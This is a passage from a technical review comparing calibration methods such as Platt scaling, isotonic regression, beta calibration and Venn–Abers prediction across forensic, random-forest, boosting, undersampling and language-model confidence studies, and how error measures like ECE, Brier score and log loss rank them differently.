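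Morrison prefers the new method partly because its outputs are closer to the perfect normal system than those of logistic regression when the two have about the same Cllr. A weakness of this argument is that many perfectly calibrated systems do not have normal log likelihood ratios, and Morrison acknowledges that another family would have given another target. The two methods also order the pairs almost identically, so their refinement loss is almost the same, and if their Cllr is equal, their calibration loss must be about equal too. The stronger argument for the new method is its behaviour in the worst draws.

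In the glass data, the software had assigned a score of minus infinity to about 80% of the different-source pairs, and Morrison replaced these with the lowest finite score. Logistic regression gave these pairs a likelihood ratio of about 1 in 10⁷⁶, and the new method gave them about 1 in 468,000. Despite this difference, the two methods had nearly the same Cllr, because its penalty for a confident correct answer is close to zero.

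The new method was not cautious with high likelihood ratios, the largest of which was about 10¹⁵, from only 320 sources. ELUB, the bounding method that performed worst in Wang and Hughes's simulation, had limited the likelihood ratios from the same data to between about 1 in 300 and 34,000. These differences would matter far more to a court than the average cost suggests.

### Random forests with known probabilities

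The forensic simulations start with scores, whereas Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random forest calibration*, start with synthetic cases and train a random forest on them. They know the true probability q of each case from the distributions that generated it. Their true calibration error is the sum over both classes of the squared difference between predicted and true probability, which equals 2(p − q)² when the predicted probability is p.

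This error is stricter than distance from the true calibration map because q can differ between cases with the same score. In the earlier example, where patients all score 0.3 but have real risks of 10% or 50%, even the best possible calibrator has a true calibration error of 0.08.

In one experiment, the cases in each class came from a normal distribution, and the researchers moved the two distributions apart in 20 steps, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 features per case. Calibration helped most when the classes overlapped heavily and there were few features. In that situation an untuned forest gives probabilities that are too extreme, and every calibrator improved on it. With more features, the trees differed more and the problem shrank.

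Another experiment varied the number of calibration labels. Each class was a mixture of four normal clusters in two dimensions, which makes the boundary between the classes irregular. The data set had 2,000 cases, twice as many as the earlier ones. The calibration set ranged from 2% to 100% of the size of the training set, so the smallest had at most about 20 cases and the largest at most about 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 100 runs.

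They ranked the calibrators by how few labels each needed to reach a stable, low error:

1. parameterized probability adjustment, which has one parameter and moves every prediction towards its more likely class
2. beta calibration
3. Platt scaling
4. Venn–Abers prediction
5. isotonic regression
6. isotonic regression on a score that combines the rankings of the individual trees

The order of the methods fairly closely follows the number of quantities each has to estimate. Isotonic regression did poorly with small calibration sets and well with large ones, as the worked comparison of bias and variance suggests. Venn–Abers prediction needed fewer labels than isotonic regression, although it uses the same fits, probably because merging its two probabilities softens the extreme values. Even with the largest calibration set, no calibrator matched a forest whose settings, such as maximum tree depth,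 were tuned by cross-validation. The study did not include histogram binning.

### Thirty real data sets

Shaker and Hüllermeier then used 30 public data sets with between 130 and 14,980 cases. They split each into ten parts, used one for testing and one for calibration, trained the forest on the rest and repeated the procedure five times. The calibration sets therefore held between 13 and about 1,500 labels.

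The table averages their results separately for the 15 smallest data sets, which have up to 57 calibration labels, and the 15 largest, which have at least 77. Two of the small data sets have the same size and identical results, so they are probably the same data under two names.

| Method | Brier score, small sets | Brier score, large sets | Log loss, small sets | Log loss, large sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
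| Tuned forest, no calibrator | 0.094 | 0.082 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Platt scaling | 0.098 | 0.082 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Beta calibration | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Venn–Abers prediction | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.109 | 0.083 | 1.58 | 0.46 |

Platt scaling had a lower Brier score than isotonic regression on 28 of the 30 data sets. The exceptions were the largest data set and one on which the tuned forest was already perfect. The average gap was 0.011 on the small sets and 0.0015 on the large ones, so most of isotonic regression's disadvantage disappeared with more labels.

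The methods differ much more in log loss, because it heavily penalizes isotonic regression's outputs of exactly 0 or 1 when they are wrong. Venn–Abers prediction avoids such outputs and comes close to Platt scaling. Beta calibration also did badly on the small sets, and on the smallest, with 13 calibration labels, its log loss was 1.23, compared with 0.34 for Platt scaling. Its third parameter is hard to estimate from so few cases, and Platt's smoothed targets, if the software used them, would have protected Platt scaling.

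Calibration helped little. On the Brier score, the tuned forest without calibration was as good as the best calibrators on the large sets and better on the small ones. The calibrated results resemble those of the tuned forest even where the tuned and default forests differ sharply, which suggests that the calibrators were applied to the tuned forest and had little bias left to remove. An uncalibrated forest also doesn't need a tenth of the data set aside for calibration.

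The largest data set, of brain activity recordings, was an exception. Tuning made the forest much worse there, raising its Brier score from 0.068 with the default settings to 0.200. All four calibrators reduced the tuned forest's score to about 0.178, but they could not recover what the forest had failed to learn.

With a random forest, the calibrator can use the whole training set. Each tree trains on a random sample that leaves out about a third of the cases, so the trees not trained on a case can score it without bias. Shaker and Hüllermeier found that calibrating on these scores improved the accuracy, Brier score and log loss of Platt scaling, beta calibration, isotonic regression and Venn–Abers prediction.

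The ranking changes again with ECE. Venn–Abers prediction had the lowest average, 0.064, followed by the tuned forest at 0.077, isotonic regression at 0.080, beta calibration at 0.092 and Platt scaling at 0.094. Shaker and Hüllermeier warn against giving this ranking much weight, because isotonic regression and Venn–Abers prediction concentrated their outputs in fewer bins in their simulations, which makes the estimate in each bin more stable and tends to lower the ECE.

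### The four studies compared

| Study | Methods | Score distribution | Calibration labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Common methods of converting scores into likelihood ratios | Several shapes | Several sizes | Large variation with small sets; each method's behaviour depends on the shape and the score |
| Wang and Hughes | Logistic regression and three cautious methods | Skewed, with very unequal spreads | 20 positives and 380 negatives, up to 100 and 9,900 | Logistic regression has the lowest mean Cllr at every size; the regularised and Bayesian methods vary less with few speakers |
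| Morrison, repeated draws | Logistic, isotonic and bi-Gaussianized | Normal, equal variance | 50 positives and 1,225 negatives; 100 and 4,950 | Isotonic regression is worst; logistic regression has a slightly better median but worse outliers than the new method |
| Morrison, single draw | The same three | Normal and skewed | 100 positives and 4,950 negatives | All within 0.006 in Cllr |
| Morrison, real scores | The same three | Voices; glass | 111 positives and 9,719 negatives; 320 and 51,040 | All within 0.004 for voices and 0.001 for glass |
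| Shaker and Hüllermeier, simulation | Platt, beta, isotonic, Venn–Abers and two others | Forest scores for mixtures of normal clusters | 2% to 100% of the training set | Beta calibration and Platt scaling need fewer labels than isotonic regression, which does well with many |
| Shaker and Hüllermeier, real data | Platt, beta, isotonic, Venn–Abers and others | Forest scores on 30 data sets | 13 to about 1,500 | Platt scaling has a lower Brier score than isotonic regression on 28 sets; the gap nearly closes on the large ones |

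## How the choice of error measure changes the ranking

Equal-mass histogram binning can rank first or last among the same calibrators on the same data, depending on the error measure. Berta and colleagues applied 19 calibrators to the outputs of eight kinds of classifier on 104 data sets and averaged the change in each measure on test cases. The table gives ranks out of 20, counting the uncalibrated scores as a method.

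| Calibrator | Brier score | Log loss | ECE (15 bins) | Kuiper metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta calibration | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 6 | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Venn–Abers prediction | 9 | 4 | 7 | 17 |
| Isotonic regression | 12 | 20 | 5 | 16 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 13 | 10 | 19 | 10 |
| Equal-width bins | 16 | 17 | 4 | 20 |
| None | 18 | 16 | 20 | 14 |
| Equal-mass bins | 20 | 18 | 1 | 19 |

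The Kuiper metric measures calibration without bins. It is the largest net total of the errors over any stretch of the probability scale.

Differences between neighbouring ranks mean little, because the average change in Brier score across the 20 methods ranged only from an improvement of 0.0036 to a worsening of 0.0044, and the change varied widely between data sets. The reversal in binning's ranking is much clearer, because equal-mass bins lowered ECE by 0.024, compared with 0.010 for beta calibration, but made the Brier score worse.

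### Why binning gets a low ECE

Even perfect probabilities have an ECE above 0 on a finite test set. In a bin with m test cases and a true probability of p, the observed share of positives differs from p by about 0.8·√(p(1−p)/m) on average. ECE adds up the absolute values of these differences, so they cannot cancel between bins. The total grows when the predictions occupy more bins, because each bin then has fewer cases.

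A calibrator with few distinct outputs occupies only a few bins. The table below assumes a test set of 1,000 cases and calibrated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the earlier worked comparison. All four predictors have a true calibration error of 0, because each output equals the true share of positives among the cases that receive it. The ECE column gives the average result with 15 equal-width bins.

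| Prediction | Average measured ECE | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 0.038 | 0.167 |
| Ten values (0.05, 0.15, … 0.95) | 0.032 | 0.168 |
| Two values (0.25 and 0.75) | 0.015 | 0.188 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.250 |

ECE and the Brier score rank the predictors in opposite orders. With 10,000 test cases the ECE values shrink to 0.012, 0.010, 0.005 and 0.004, but the order stays the same. The Brier score rises down the table because each coarser prediction loses some of the information in the original score, and ECE does not measure that loss.

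Binned ECE can also be too low, because errors of opposite sign in the same bin cancel, as in the extreme case that Kumar and colleagues constructed. This can lower the measured error of a smooth curve, which has many outputs in each bin, but usually only a little. In the uniform example, the best Platt curve on the raw score crosses the true map three times, so errors can cancel in at most three of the 15 bins.

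Some estimators of calibration error use smoothing instead of bins. Berta and colleagues consider these more robust but note that they may favour smooth calibrators. Berta and colleagues report ECE as a diagnostic but do not rank methods by it.

### The argument for post-hoc improvement

To rank calibrators, Berta and colleagues use post-hoc improvement, which is the average proper loss of the original scores minus the average loss after calibration, on the same test cases:

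Φ = loss(original scores) − loss(calibrated scores).

The argument for Φ relies on the fact that no function of the score can reduce refinement loss. For the Brier score, refinement loss is the average variance of the label among cases with the same output, so merging groups with different shares of positives raises it. For example, two equally large groups with 10% and 50% positives have label variances of 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. Merging them gives a group with 30% positives and a variance of 0.21. The increase of 0.04 is the squared difference between each group's share and the merged share.

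Since a proper loss is the sum of calibration loss and refinement loss,

Φ = (fall in calibration loss) − (rise in refinement loss).

The second term is never negative, so a positive Φ means calibration loss has fallen by at least Φ. We can conclude this without estimating the calibration error itself, which is the difficult part.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, so a negative Φ doesn't mean that the calibrator made the probabilities less calibrated. In the earlier example with 100 cases, changing the scores of 0.8 to 0.6 gave Φ = 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02. Replacing every score with 0.4 removed the same calibration loss, but Φ was −0.02 because refinement loss rose by 0.04.

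Φ is also the same for a calibrator that does nothing and one that removes 0.02 of calibration loss but adds 0.02 of refinement loss. A hospital that prints a risk on a patient's letter might prefer the second calibrator, while one that uses the risk to order a waiting list would prefer the first. The argument holds for expected losses, but on a small test set Φ can be positive by chance.

The ranking also depends on how results are combined across experiments. On 13 computer vision experiments, Venn–Abers prediction had the largest average gain in Brier score, 0.035, just ahead of Platt scaling on log-odds at 0.034. When Berta and colleagues counted how often each method beat the others, Platt scaling came first and Venn–Abers prediction fourth. Unlike a count of wins, an average depends on the size of each gain, so it gives more weight to experiments where the original scores were bad.

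Berta and colleagues ran every method with fixed settings, including ten bins for histogram binning at every sample size. Histogram binning's poor Brier scores are therefore evidence against using ten bins, and choosing the number of bins for each calibration set might improve them.

### Why the Brier score and log loss disagree

The Brier score and log loss are both proper, yet isotonic regression ranks 12th on one and last on the other. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1989 result that explains how this can happen. Any proper score is a weighted mix of the losses from simple decisions, in which a user acts whenever the probability is at least τ and loses τ for a false alarm and 1−τ for a miss. Weighting every threshold τ equally gives half the Brier score, while weighting each by 1/(τ(1−τ)) gives log loss.

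Log loss gives a decision threshold of 1% about 25 times as much weight as a threshold of 50%. Calibrators whose predictions differ only near 0 and 1 can therefore have very different log losses but almost the same Brier score.

Isotonic regression is weakest under log loss. It gives a probability of 0 to every calibration case that scores below the lowest positive, since all of those cases are negative. A new positive is equally likely to take any of the N₊ + 1 possible ranks among the N₊ calibration positives, so it scores below all of them with probability 1/(N₊ + 1). With 99 positives in the calibration set, about one new positive in 100 gets a probability of 0 and an infinite log loss, although interpolation between calibration scores gives a few of these cases a nonzero probability. Similarly, a new negative that scores above every calibration negative can get a probability of 1 and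 an infinite log loss.

This calculation does not depend on the classifier. A larger calibration set makes it less likely that any given positive in the test set gets a predicted probability of 0, but does not rule it out. If the test set has as many positives as the calibration set, the chance that at least one test positive gets a 0 is about one half, however large the two sets are.

Software usually avoids infinite log losses by replacing predicted probabilities of 0 with a tiny number. If that number is 10⁻⁸, each event that occurs after being given probability 0 adds 18.4 to the total loss, and if it is 10⁻¹⁵, each adds 34.5. Isotonic regression's average log loss therefore depends partly on an arbitrary constant, while its Brier score barely changes, because the squared error of a prediction cannot exceed 1.

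Venn–Abers prediction also uses isotonic fits but never outputs exactly 0 or 1. In the computer vision experiments, it cut the average log loss by 1.15, while isotonic regression raised it by 0.23. Both lowered the Brier score by at least 0.03. Isotonic regression therefore ranks last on log loss mostly because of its two end steps, where it can output exactly 0 or 1.

### The calibrated size ratio

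*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes a measure that gives even more weight to confident errors. The calibrated size ratio adds up 1/(1 − confidence) over the wrong predictions, where confidence is the probability given to the predicted class, and divides the sum by the total number of predictions. If a calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.99, about 10 are wrong and each adds 100, so the ratio is about 1. If 30 are wrong, the ratio is 3, because a calibrated model would need 3,000 such predictions, on average, to make 30 errors.

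For calibrated predictions, the ratio has a standard deviation of √(Σ c/(1−c))/N, where c is each prediction's confidence. In the example this is 0.31, so a ratio of 3 is very unlikely to arise by chance. ECE can miss such errors. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that a single wrong prediction with confidence close enough to 1 can make the ratio arbitrarily large while ECE stays below 1/N.

They trained XGBoost on 15 data sets, ten with two classes and five with more, and fitted the calibrators on held-out cases. They call a set of predictions risky if its ratio is more than one standard deviation above 1.

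| | Uncalibrated | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky data sets | 6 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| More than three standard deviations above 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Average ratio | 1.12 | 326,167 | 0.90 |

One data set, on wine quality, has identical ratios in all three columns, so calibration apparently changed nothing there. Without this data set, the counts are 5, 10 and 2 of 14.

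The average ratio of 326,167 is a poor measure of how bad isotonic regression's probabilities were. Martin-Maroto and colleagues replaced a confidence of 1 with 1 − 10⁻⁸, so every wrong prediction made with certainty adds 100 million to the sum. On the diabetes data, with 154 test cases, the ratio was 649,352, which corresponds to one such error. The reported standard deviation implies that 17 predictions had a confidence of 1, so 16 of them were right. On the Adult Income data, the same calculation gives 3,221 predictions made with certainty, of which five were wrong. A calibrated confidence for that group would have been about 99.8%.

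These faults matter to anyone who treats 100% as a guarantee, but they affect few cases and barely change other measures. On Adult Income, isotonic regression beat Platt scaling on ECE (0.012 against 0.019) and the Brier score (0.092 against 0.095), but its ratio was 33,202, against 0.92 for Platt scaling.

The test for risk is also one-sided, which helps Platt scaling. A ratio below 1 means that the confident predictions were wrong less often than their probabilities implied, and Martin-Maroto and colleagues count this as safe. After Platt scaling, the ratio was more than three standard deviations below 1 on seven of the 15 data sets. On a data set of forest cover types it was 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.02. These probabilities were too cautious, which is also a form of miscalibration and can lead to bad decisions.

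### Calibration measures built on isotonic regression

Isotonic regression can also be used to measure calibration. Forensic scientists commonly compute the log-likelihood-ratio cost, Cllr, of a system's outputs on test data, fit isotonic regression to those same outputs and their labels, and compute Cllr again on the recalibrated outputs. The drop in Cllr estimates the system's calibration loss. This method needs no bins, but isotonic regression is fitted and scored on the same cases, so it also fits their chance fluctuations.

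Morrison (2021), in *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics*, measured the effect in a simulation. The scores in both classes were normal with equal variance, so logistic regression had exactly the right form. Morrison drew a calibration set and a test set, each with 50 same-source and 1,225 different-source scores, and repeated this 10,000 times. After logistic calibration, the test values of Cllr centred on the true value of 0.240. After the extra isotonic fit, they were usually below 0.240, so the measure showed a calibration loss when there was none.

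In Morrison's later comparison of calibrators, isotonic regression's Cllr on its own training scores was 0.020 lower than that of the true likelihood ratios. The measure would have included this gap as miscalibration, which gives a rough idea of the size of the error.

Morrison simulated perfectly calibrated systems that separated the classes to different degrees, with 50, 100 or 300 same-source scores. A good measure should give them all about the same value, but the first measure's median varied 27-fold between systems. For a second measure, the average distance between the isotonic fit and the diagonal, the median varied 5-fold. The 27-fold figure exaggerates the problem, because the systems' true Cllr ranged from 0.710 to 0.007, and a system with almost no loss has little room for spurious loss. Morrison also concedes that the best-separated system was rather extreme.

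Morrison's conclusion covers only systems that a forensic scientist has already calibrated and is about to use in a case, not the choice between systems. The overfitting also matters for that choice. A calibrator with few distinct outputs gives the extra isotonic fit little freedom to follow noise, so the measure will tend to favour binning, much as ECE does. Larger test sets reduce the effect.

### Cutoff calibration error

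Rossellini and colleagues look for a calibration measure that users can both estimate reliably and rely on when making decisions. Their cutoff calibration error is

the largest value of |average of (Y − p)·1{p is in I}| over all intervals I,

where p is the output, Y is the label, and 1{…} is 1 for cases inside the interval and 0 for the rest. If a calibrator's outputs are 5 points too high for the lower half of the cases and 5 points too low for the upper half, the cutoff error is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, while the true ECE is 0.05.

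Rossellini and colleagues prove that if a user acts when the predicted probability is above some threshold, no order-preserving change to the probabilities could lower the user's average loss by more than twice the cutoff error. ECE gives a stronger guarantee that covers every possible change, but nobody can verify it for continuous outputs without assumptions about the data. Users can estimate the cutoff error for any outputs, with an estimation error of order 1/√n from n test cases.

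For isotonic regression, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the cutoff error is at most

(30 + 2√(2 ln(2/δ))) / √n,

whatever the true map, even if it falls in places. Plain Platt scaling has no such guarantee. Rossellini and colleagues give an example with four possible scores in which the best logistic curve stays miscalibrated with unlimited data, and they propose a modified version of Platt scaling that does have the guarantee.

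This result favours isotonic regression only when the calibration set is very large. With δ = 0.1, the bound is about 35/√n, which exceeds 1, the largest possible error, until n passes about 1,200. In the uniform example, Platt scaling on probabilities has a permanent cutoff error of about 0.009, and the bound for isotonic regression falls to that level only at about 15 million labels. The actual error of isotonic regression is far smaller than the bound, but the theorem does not help a user with 1,000 labels choose between the methods.

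The Kuiper metric in the first table estimates nearly the same quantity, but its ranking is the reverse of what the theorem might suggest. Beta calibration ranks 4th and Platt scaling on log-odds 8th, while isotonic regression ranks 16th, behind the uncalibrated scores. Part of the reason may be how the software handles tied outputs. Centred isotonic regression, which replaces the flat steps with sloping lines, ranks 2nd, although it should have similar errors to ordinary isotonic regression over any long interval.

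Like ECE, the cutoff error does not measure lost refinement. A constant prediction at the base rate has a cutoff error of 0, even though no order-preserving change to that constant can recover the lost information.

### Comparing predictions by their value for decisions

A measure of usefulness has to count both calibration and refinement. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares two predictors by the largest difference in their payoffs over all decision problems, for users who take the probabilities at face value. To make the problems comparable, the paper limits how much the payoff of any action can depend on the outcome.

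In one of their examples, it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50% and is perfectly calibrated. Another says 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is right on all of them. On the remaining days it says 49% when the true chance is 51%, or 51% when the true chance is 49%. The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, but every user does at least as well with it as with the first.

Feng and colleagues also tested six recalibration methods, including binning, isotonic regression and scaling, on forecasts of weather and Bitcoin by four language models. Several widely used methods made the forecasts less useful by this measure on a substantial share of the tasks, even when they reduced ECE. This agrees with the results for ECE and the Brier score above. But the measure takes the worst case over all decision problems, so a large gap may come from a problem that no user faces. Someone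 who knows the costs of a false alarm and a miss can instead compute the average cost at the threshold those costs imply.

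## Experiments on the scores of particular classifiers

The way a classifier computes its scores affects the errors in those scores, and so which calibrator suits them. AdaBoost is the best-studied example. It trains a series of simple classifiers, usually decision trees, each giving more weight to the cases that earlier ones got wrong. The score of a new case is the weighted share of these classifiers that vote "positive".

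### Boosted trees and the 2,000-label rule

In *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012, first presented in 2005), Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana ran AdaBoost on eight two-class problems, including forest cover types, handwritten letters, particle physics and two medical data sets. After 1,024 rounds, plots of the observed share of positives against the score were S-shaped on all eight problems. On seven of them, the scores never came close to 0 or 1. They draw on an earlier analysis in which AdaBoost reduces certainty on easy cases to increase it on cases near the boundary.

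Platt scaling can fit an S-shaped map. The table gives the average log loss on the test cases for full decision trees and for stumps, which are trees with a single split.

| | No calibration | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Logistic correction | Boosting on log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 0.607 | 0.464 | 0.466 | 0.469 | 0.491 |
| Full trees | 0.484 | 0.380 | 0.381 | 0.560 | 0.499 |

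The loss values are probably in bits, because the loss on the physics problem was still 0.83 after Platt scaling, and a constant prediction of 0.5 would score 0.69 in natural logarithms.

Logistic correction converts AdaBoost's scores to probabilities without a calibration set. In theory, the total of signed votes, F, estimates half the log-odds, so 1/(1 + e^(−2F)) should be a probability. This worked for stumps, but full trees can separate the training classes perfectly, which makes F very large in magnitude and pushes the corrected outputs to 0 or 1.

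Platt scaling had a lower loss than isotonic regression on six of the eight problems with full trees and on seven with stumps, but the average gap was only 0.002. The number of calibration cases mattered more. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied it from 32 to 8,192, with ten trials per problem, and Platt scaling had the lower squared error below about 2,000. Under the large-sample formulas from the earlier worked comparison, a tie at 2,000 cases means that the best Platt curve misses the true map by about 3 percentage points. This figure is rough because the formulas assume evenly spread, nearly calibrated scores.

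Alasalmi and colleagues cite this paper and a companion from the same year for a minimum of 1,000 to 2,000 calibration cases, which has become a common rule of thumb. Later work confirms that isotonic regression needs more labels than Platt scaling, but not that it starts to perform better at any fixed number.

Not every kind of boosting produces the S-shape, either. XGBoost usually minimises log loss directly. In Charpentier and colleagues' simulations, Platt scaling on probabilities made the best-ranking XGBoost models worse.

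### Two probabilities from one AdaBoost model

Kull and colleagues tested seven classifiers on 41 public data sets with between 96 and 101,500 cases. In each run they trained three copies of the classifier, each on two thirds of the training data, calibrated each copy on the remaining third and averaged the three outputs. Each calibrator was therefore fitted to about 27% of the data set, or about 26 labels in the smallest data set and 255 in the median one. Only four data sets provided more than 2,000 calibration labels.

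They included two versions of AdaBoost. The original uses logistic correction and pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1, while the scikit-learn version pulls them towards 0.5. The table gives the direction of the distortion, which they illustrate on a data set of 270 heart patients. The table's last two columns give the correlation between data set size and isotonic regression's rank, where a negative value means isotonic regression did better on larger sets.

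| Classifier | Pushes scores towards | Beta calibration significantly better than Platt scaling on both measures? | Correlation, log loss | Correlation, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0 and 1 | Yes | −0.46 | −0.17 |
| AdaBoost, original | 0 and 1 | Yes | −0.07 | −0.13 |
| Logistic regression | 0 and 1 | Yes | −0.51 | −0.25 |
| Neural network | 0 and 1 | Yes | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| AdaBoost, scikit-learn | 0.5 | No | −0.01 | +0.17 |
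| Support vector machine | 0.5 | No | −0.53 | −0.29 |
| Random forest | – | No | −0.06 | −0.26 |

Platt scaling suits AdaBoost in the 2005 paper but not the original AdaBoost here, and the input scale explains much of the difference. Let f be the weighted share of positive votes and A the total weight of all votes. The sum of the signed votes is F = A·f − A·(1 − f) = A(2f − 1), and the log-odds of the corrected probability are 2F = 2A(2f − 1), which is linear in f. Platt scaling on f, as in 2005, therefore gives the same curve as Platt scaling on those log-odds. Kull and colleagues used the corrected probability itself as the input, and a logistic function of that probability cannot undo the distortion. The choice makes no difference to isotonic regression, because all these scores rank the cases in the same order.

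For the original AdaBoost, the average ranks on log loss were 1.27 for beta calibration, 2.41 for Platt scaling, 3.12 for isotonic regression and 3.20 for the uncalibrated probabilities. Beta calibration had the lowest log loss on 32 of the 41 data sets and was worse than no calibration on only one. Platt scaling was worse than no calibration on 14 data sets, all with at least 846 cases, and on none of the 19 smaller sets. On small data sets, AdaBoost's own probabilities were so poor that even Platt scaling's badly shaped curve improved them, while on larger ones they were good enough that the curve could make them worse.

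Isotonic regression beat Platt scaling on only eight data sets under log loss, but on the Brier score it performed about as well as beta calibration. Sinaga and Nair (2025) also found that how well isotonic regression compares depends on the measure. In their results, it did better than Platt scaling on ECE (0.032 against 0.039) and on the Brier score (0.025 against 0.029), but worse on log loss (0.113 against 0.104), with nearly three times the spread.

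The correlations with size are weaker evidence than they look. With 41 data sets, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.16, so there is a clear effect for naive Bayes (−0.46) and no detectable effect for random forests (−0.06). If these are ordinary correlations with the number of cases, one data set of 101,500 cases accounts for more than four fifths of the variation in size, so its result dominates the correlations. The value for random forests also changes from −0.06 to −0.26 under a different error measure. Shaker and Hüllermeier's random forests showed a much clearer benefit from size.

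The newer XGBoost simulations and the benchmark by Berta and colleagues support beta calibration over Platt scaling on probabilities. Kull and colleagues also suggested that beta calibration works regardless of data set size, but newer work does not support this. On the smallest of Shaker and Hüllermeier's data sets, beta calibration had a far higher log loss than Platt scaling. Kull and colleagues averaged three calibrated models, which probably protected their smallest fits by reducing the effect of an extreme output from any one model.

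### Classifiers trained on undersampled data

When positives are rare, people often train on all the positives and a random fraction π₀ of the negatives. This is called undersampling. It saves time and keeps the classifier from neglecting the positives, but the scores come out far too high. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, work out the correction. If γ is the true probability in the undersampled data, the probability p in the full data satisfies

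ln[p/(1−p)] = ln π₀ + ln[γ/(1−γ)].

If only a tenth of the negatives are kept, for example, a correct score of 0.5 on the undersampled data corresponds to a real probability of 9%. Platt scaling on log-odds can correct this exactly, with α = 1 and β = ln π₀. Platt scaling on probabilities cannot, even if the classifier learned the undersampled data perfectly, but it is exact if the classifier pulls its scores towards 0.5 along a logistic curve.

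They checked this with simulated classifiers whose true probabilities they knew. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points, with 100,000 calibration labels and 11% positives. The "smooth curve" column is for a method that replaces the straight line in the log-odds with a flexible curve. The "formula" column is for the equation above, applied without any labels.

| The classifier's scores | Platt, probabilities | Platt, log-odds | Smooth curve, log-odds | Isotonic regression | Formula |
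|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on the undersampled data | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Pulled towards 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 5.07 |
| Pushed towards 0 and 1 | 2.48 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 12.11 |
| Nearly perfect, with random noise | 2.23 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.15 | 2.14 |

Isotonic regression has the same error in the first three rows because the three classifiers rank the cases identically. Which of the other methods has the lowest error depends on how the scores are distorted. In the last row, noise in the classifier causes most of the error, and no calibrator can remove it.

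The simulation also shows that the 2,000-label rule generalises poorly. With 0.22% positives and scores pushed towards 0 and 1, isotonic regression had nearly twice the error of Platt scaling on log-odds at 100,000 labels (0.082 points against 0.045), and its error was still slightly higher at a million labels (0.041 against 0.039). With 11% positives, isotonic regression already had the lower error at 100,000 labels. A set of 100,000 labels with 0.22% positives contains only about 220 positives, so the total number of labels is a poor guide to how much a calibrator can learn from them.

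Phelps and colleagues then used a real forest cover data set with 38,500 cases, 7.1% of them positive. They trained a small neural network on half of the data, keeping a tenth of the negatives, and calibrated it with about 6,400 labels.

| Calibrator | Brier score | Total log loss on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.02447 | 523 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.02271 | 493 |
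| Smooth curve on log-odds | 0.02272 | 493 |
| Formula, no labels | 0.02281 | 500 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.02321 | 519 |

The formula came close to the best result, so the network was probably near the "perfect" row of the simulation, where Platt scaling on probabilities does badly. The experiment used one data set and one split, with about 460 positives each for calibration and testing. The 0.0018 gap between the two forms of Platt scaling agrees with the theory, but the gaps of 0.0001 among the best three are too small to rank them. The ranking by Berta and colleagues is consistent with these results.

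A poorly chosen calibrator can also mislead someone choosing between classifiers. With Platt scaling on probabilities, the simulated classifier that pulled its scores towards 0.5 had a lower loss than the perfect one, so a user comparing calibrated results would have picked the worse classifier.

### Fewer than 140 labels

Alasalmi and colleagues studied six real data sets with between 714 and 1,536 cases. They set aside a tenth of the training data, between 64 and 138 labels, for calibration. They calibrated all four main classifiers with an ensemble of near-isotonic fits, which are similar to isotonic regression but allow small decreases in the curve. They also tried Platt scaling for support vector machines.

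The near-isotonic fit raised the log loss in every case except naive Bayes on one data set, where the original probabilities were very poor. For support vector machines, the average log loss over the six data sets was 0.79 without calibration, 0.82 with Platt scaling and 1.98 with the near-isotonic fit. Platt scaling did little harm but never gave a reliable improvement.

Calibration also made the probabilities less accurate on synthetic data with 100 cases per class and known true probabilities. The mean squared distance from the true probabilities was 0.039 for the uncalibrated support vector machine, 0.074 after Platt scaling and 0.096 after the near-isotonic fit. The calibration sets held only about 18 cases, and setting them aside also left fewer cases for training.

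One of their conclusions seems to result from a scaling error. They report that a Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian method that should need no calibration, had about half the log loss of the other methods. On the mammography data, its log loss is 0.452 and that of Bayesian logistic regression is 0.904, exactly double, although both have a mean squared error of 0.145. The other data sets show similar ratios. One program probably counted each case's loss twice. This would not affect the comparison of calibrators, which all share one scale.

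Their remedy is to generate more calibration data by repeatedly splitting the training set, training on one part and scoring the other, and pooling the scores and labels. They then group similar scores and give the calibrator each group's average score and share of positives. This improved naive Bayes on all six data sets and random forests on five. Support vector machines and neural networks, which were already fairly well calibrated, gained little.

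Shaker and Hüllermeier also found in 2025 that isotonic regression does badly with this few labels. In their study, it helped to calibrate random forests on each case's scores from trees that did not train on it, but in Alasalmi and colleagues' study this improved results on only one of six data sets and made them significantly worse on four. Alasalmi and colleagues fitted the near-isotonic ensemble to those scores, and it may follow the noise in them more closely.

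### Language models that state their confidence

A language model can give a confidence for each answer, either by stating a number or through the probabilities it computes for its words. Calibrating this confidence is a binary problem in which a "positive" is a correct answer. The scores often clump at a few values because models tend to state round, high numbers.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked 11 small language models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions and state a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from a school science test and from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 on both tests, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Each model used about 20 different confidence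 levels on average.

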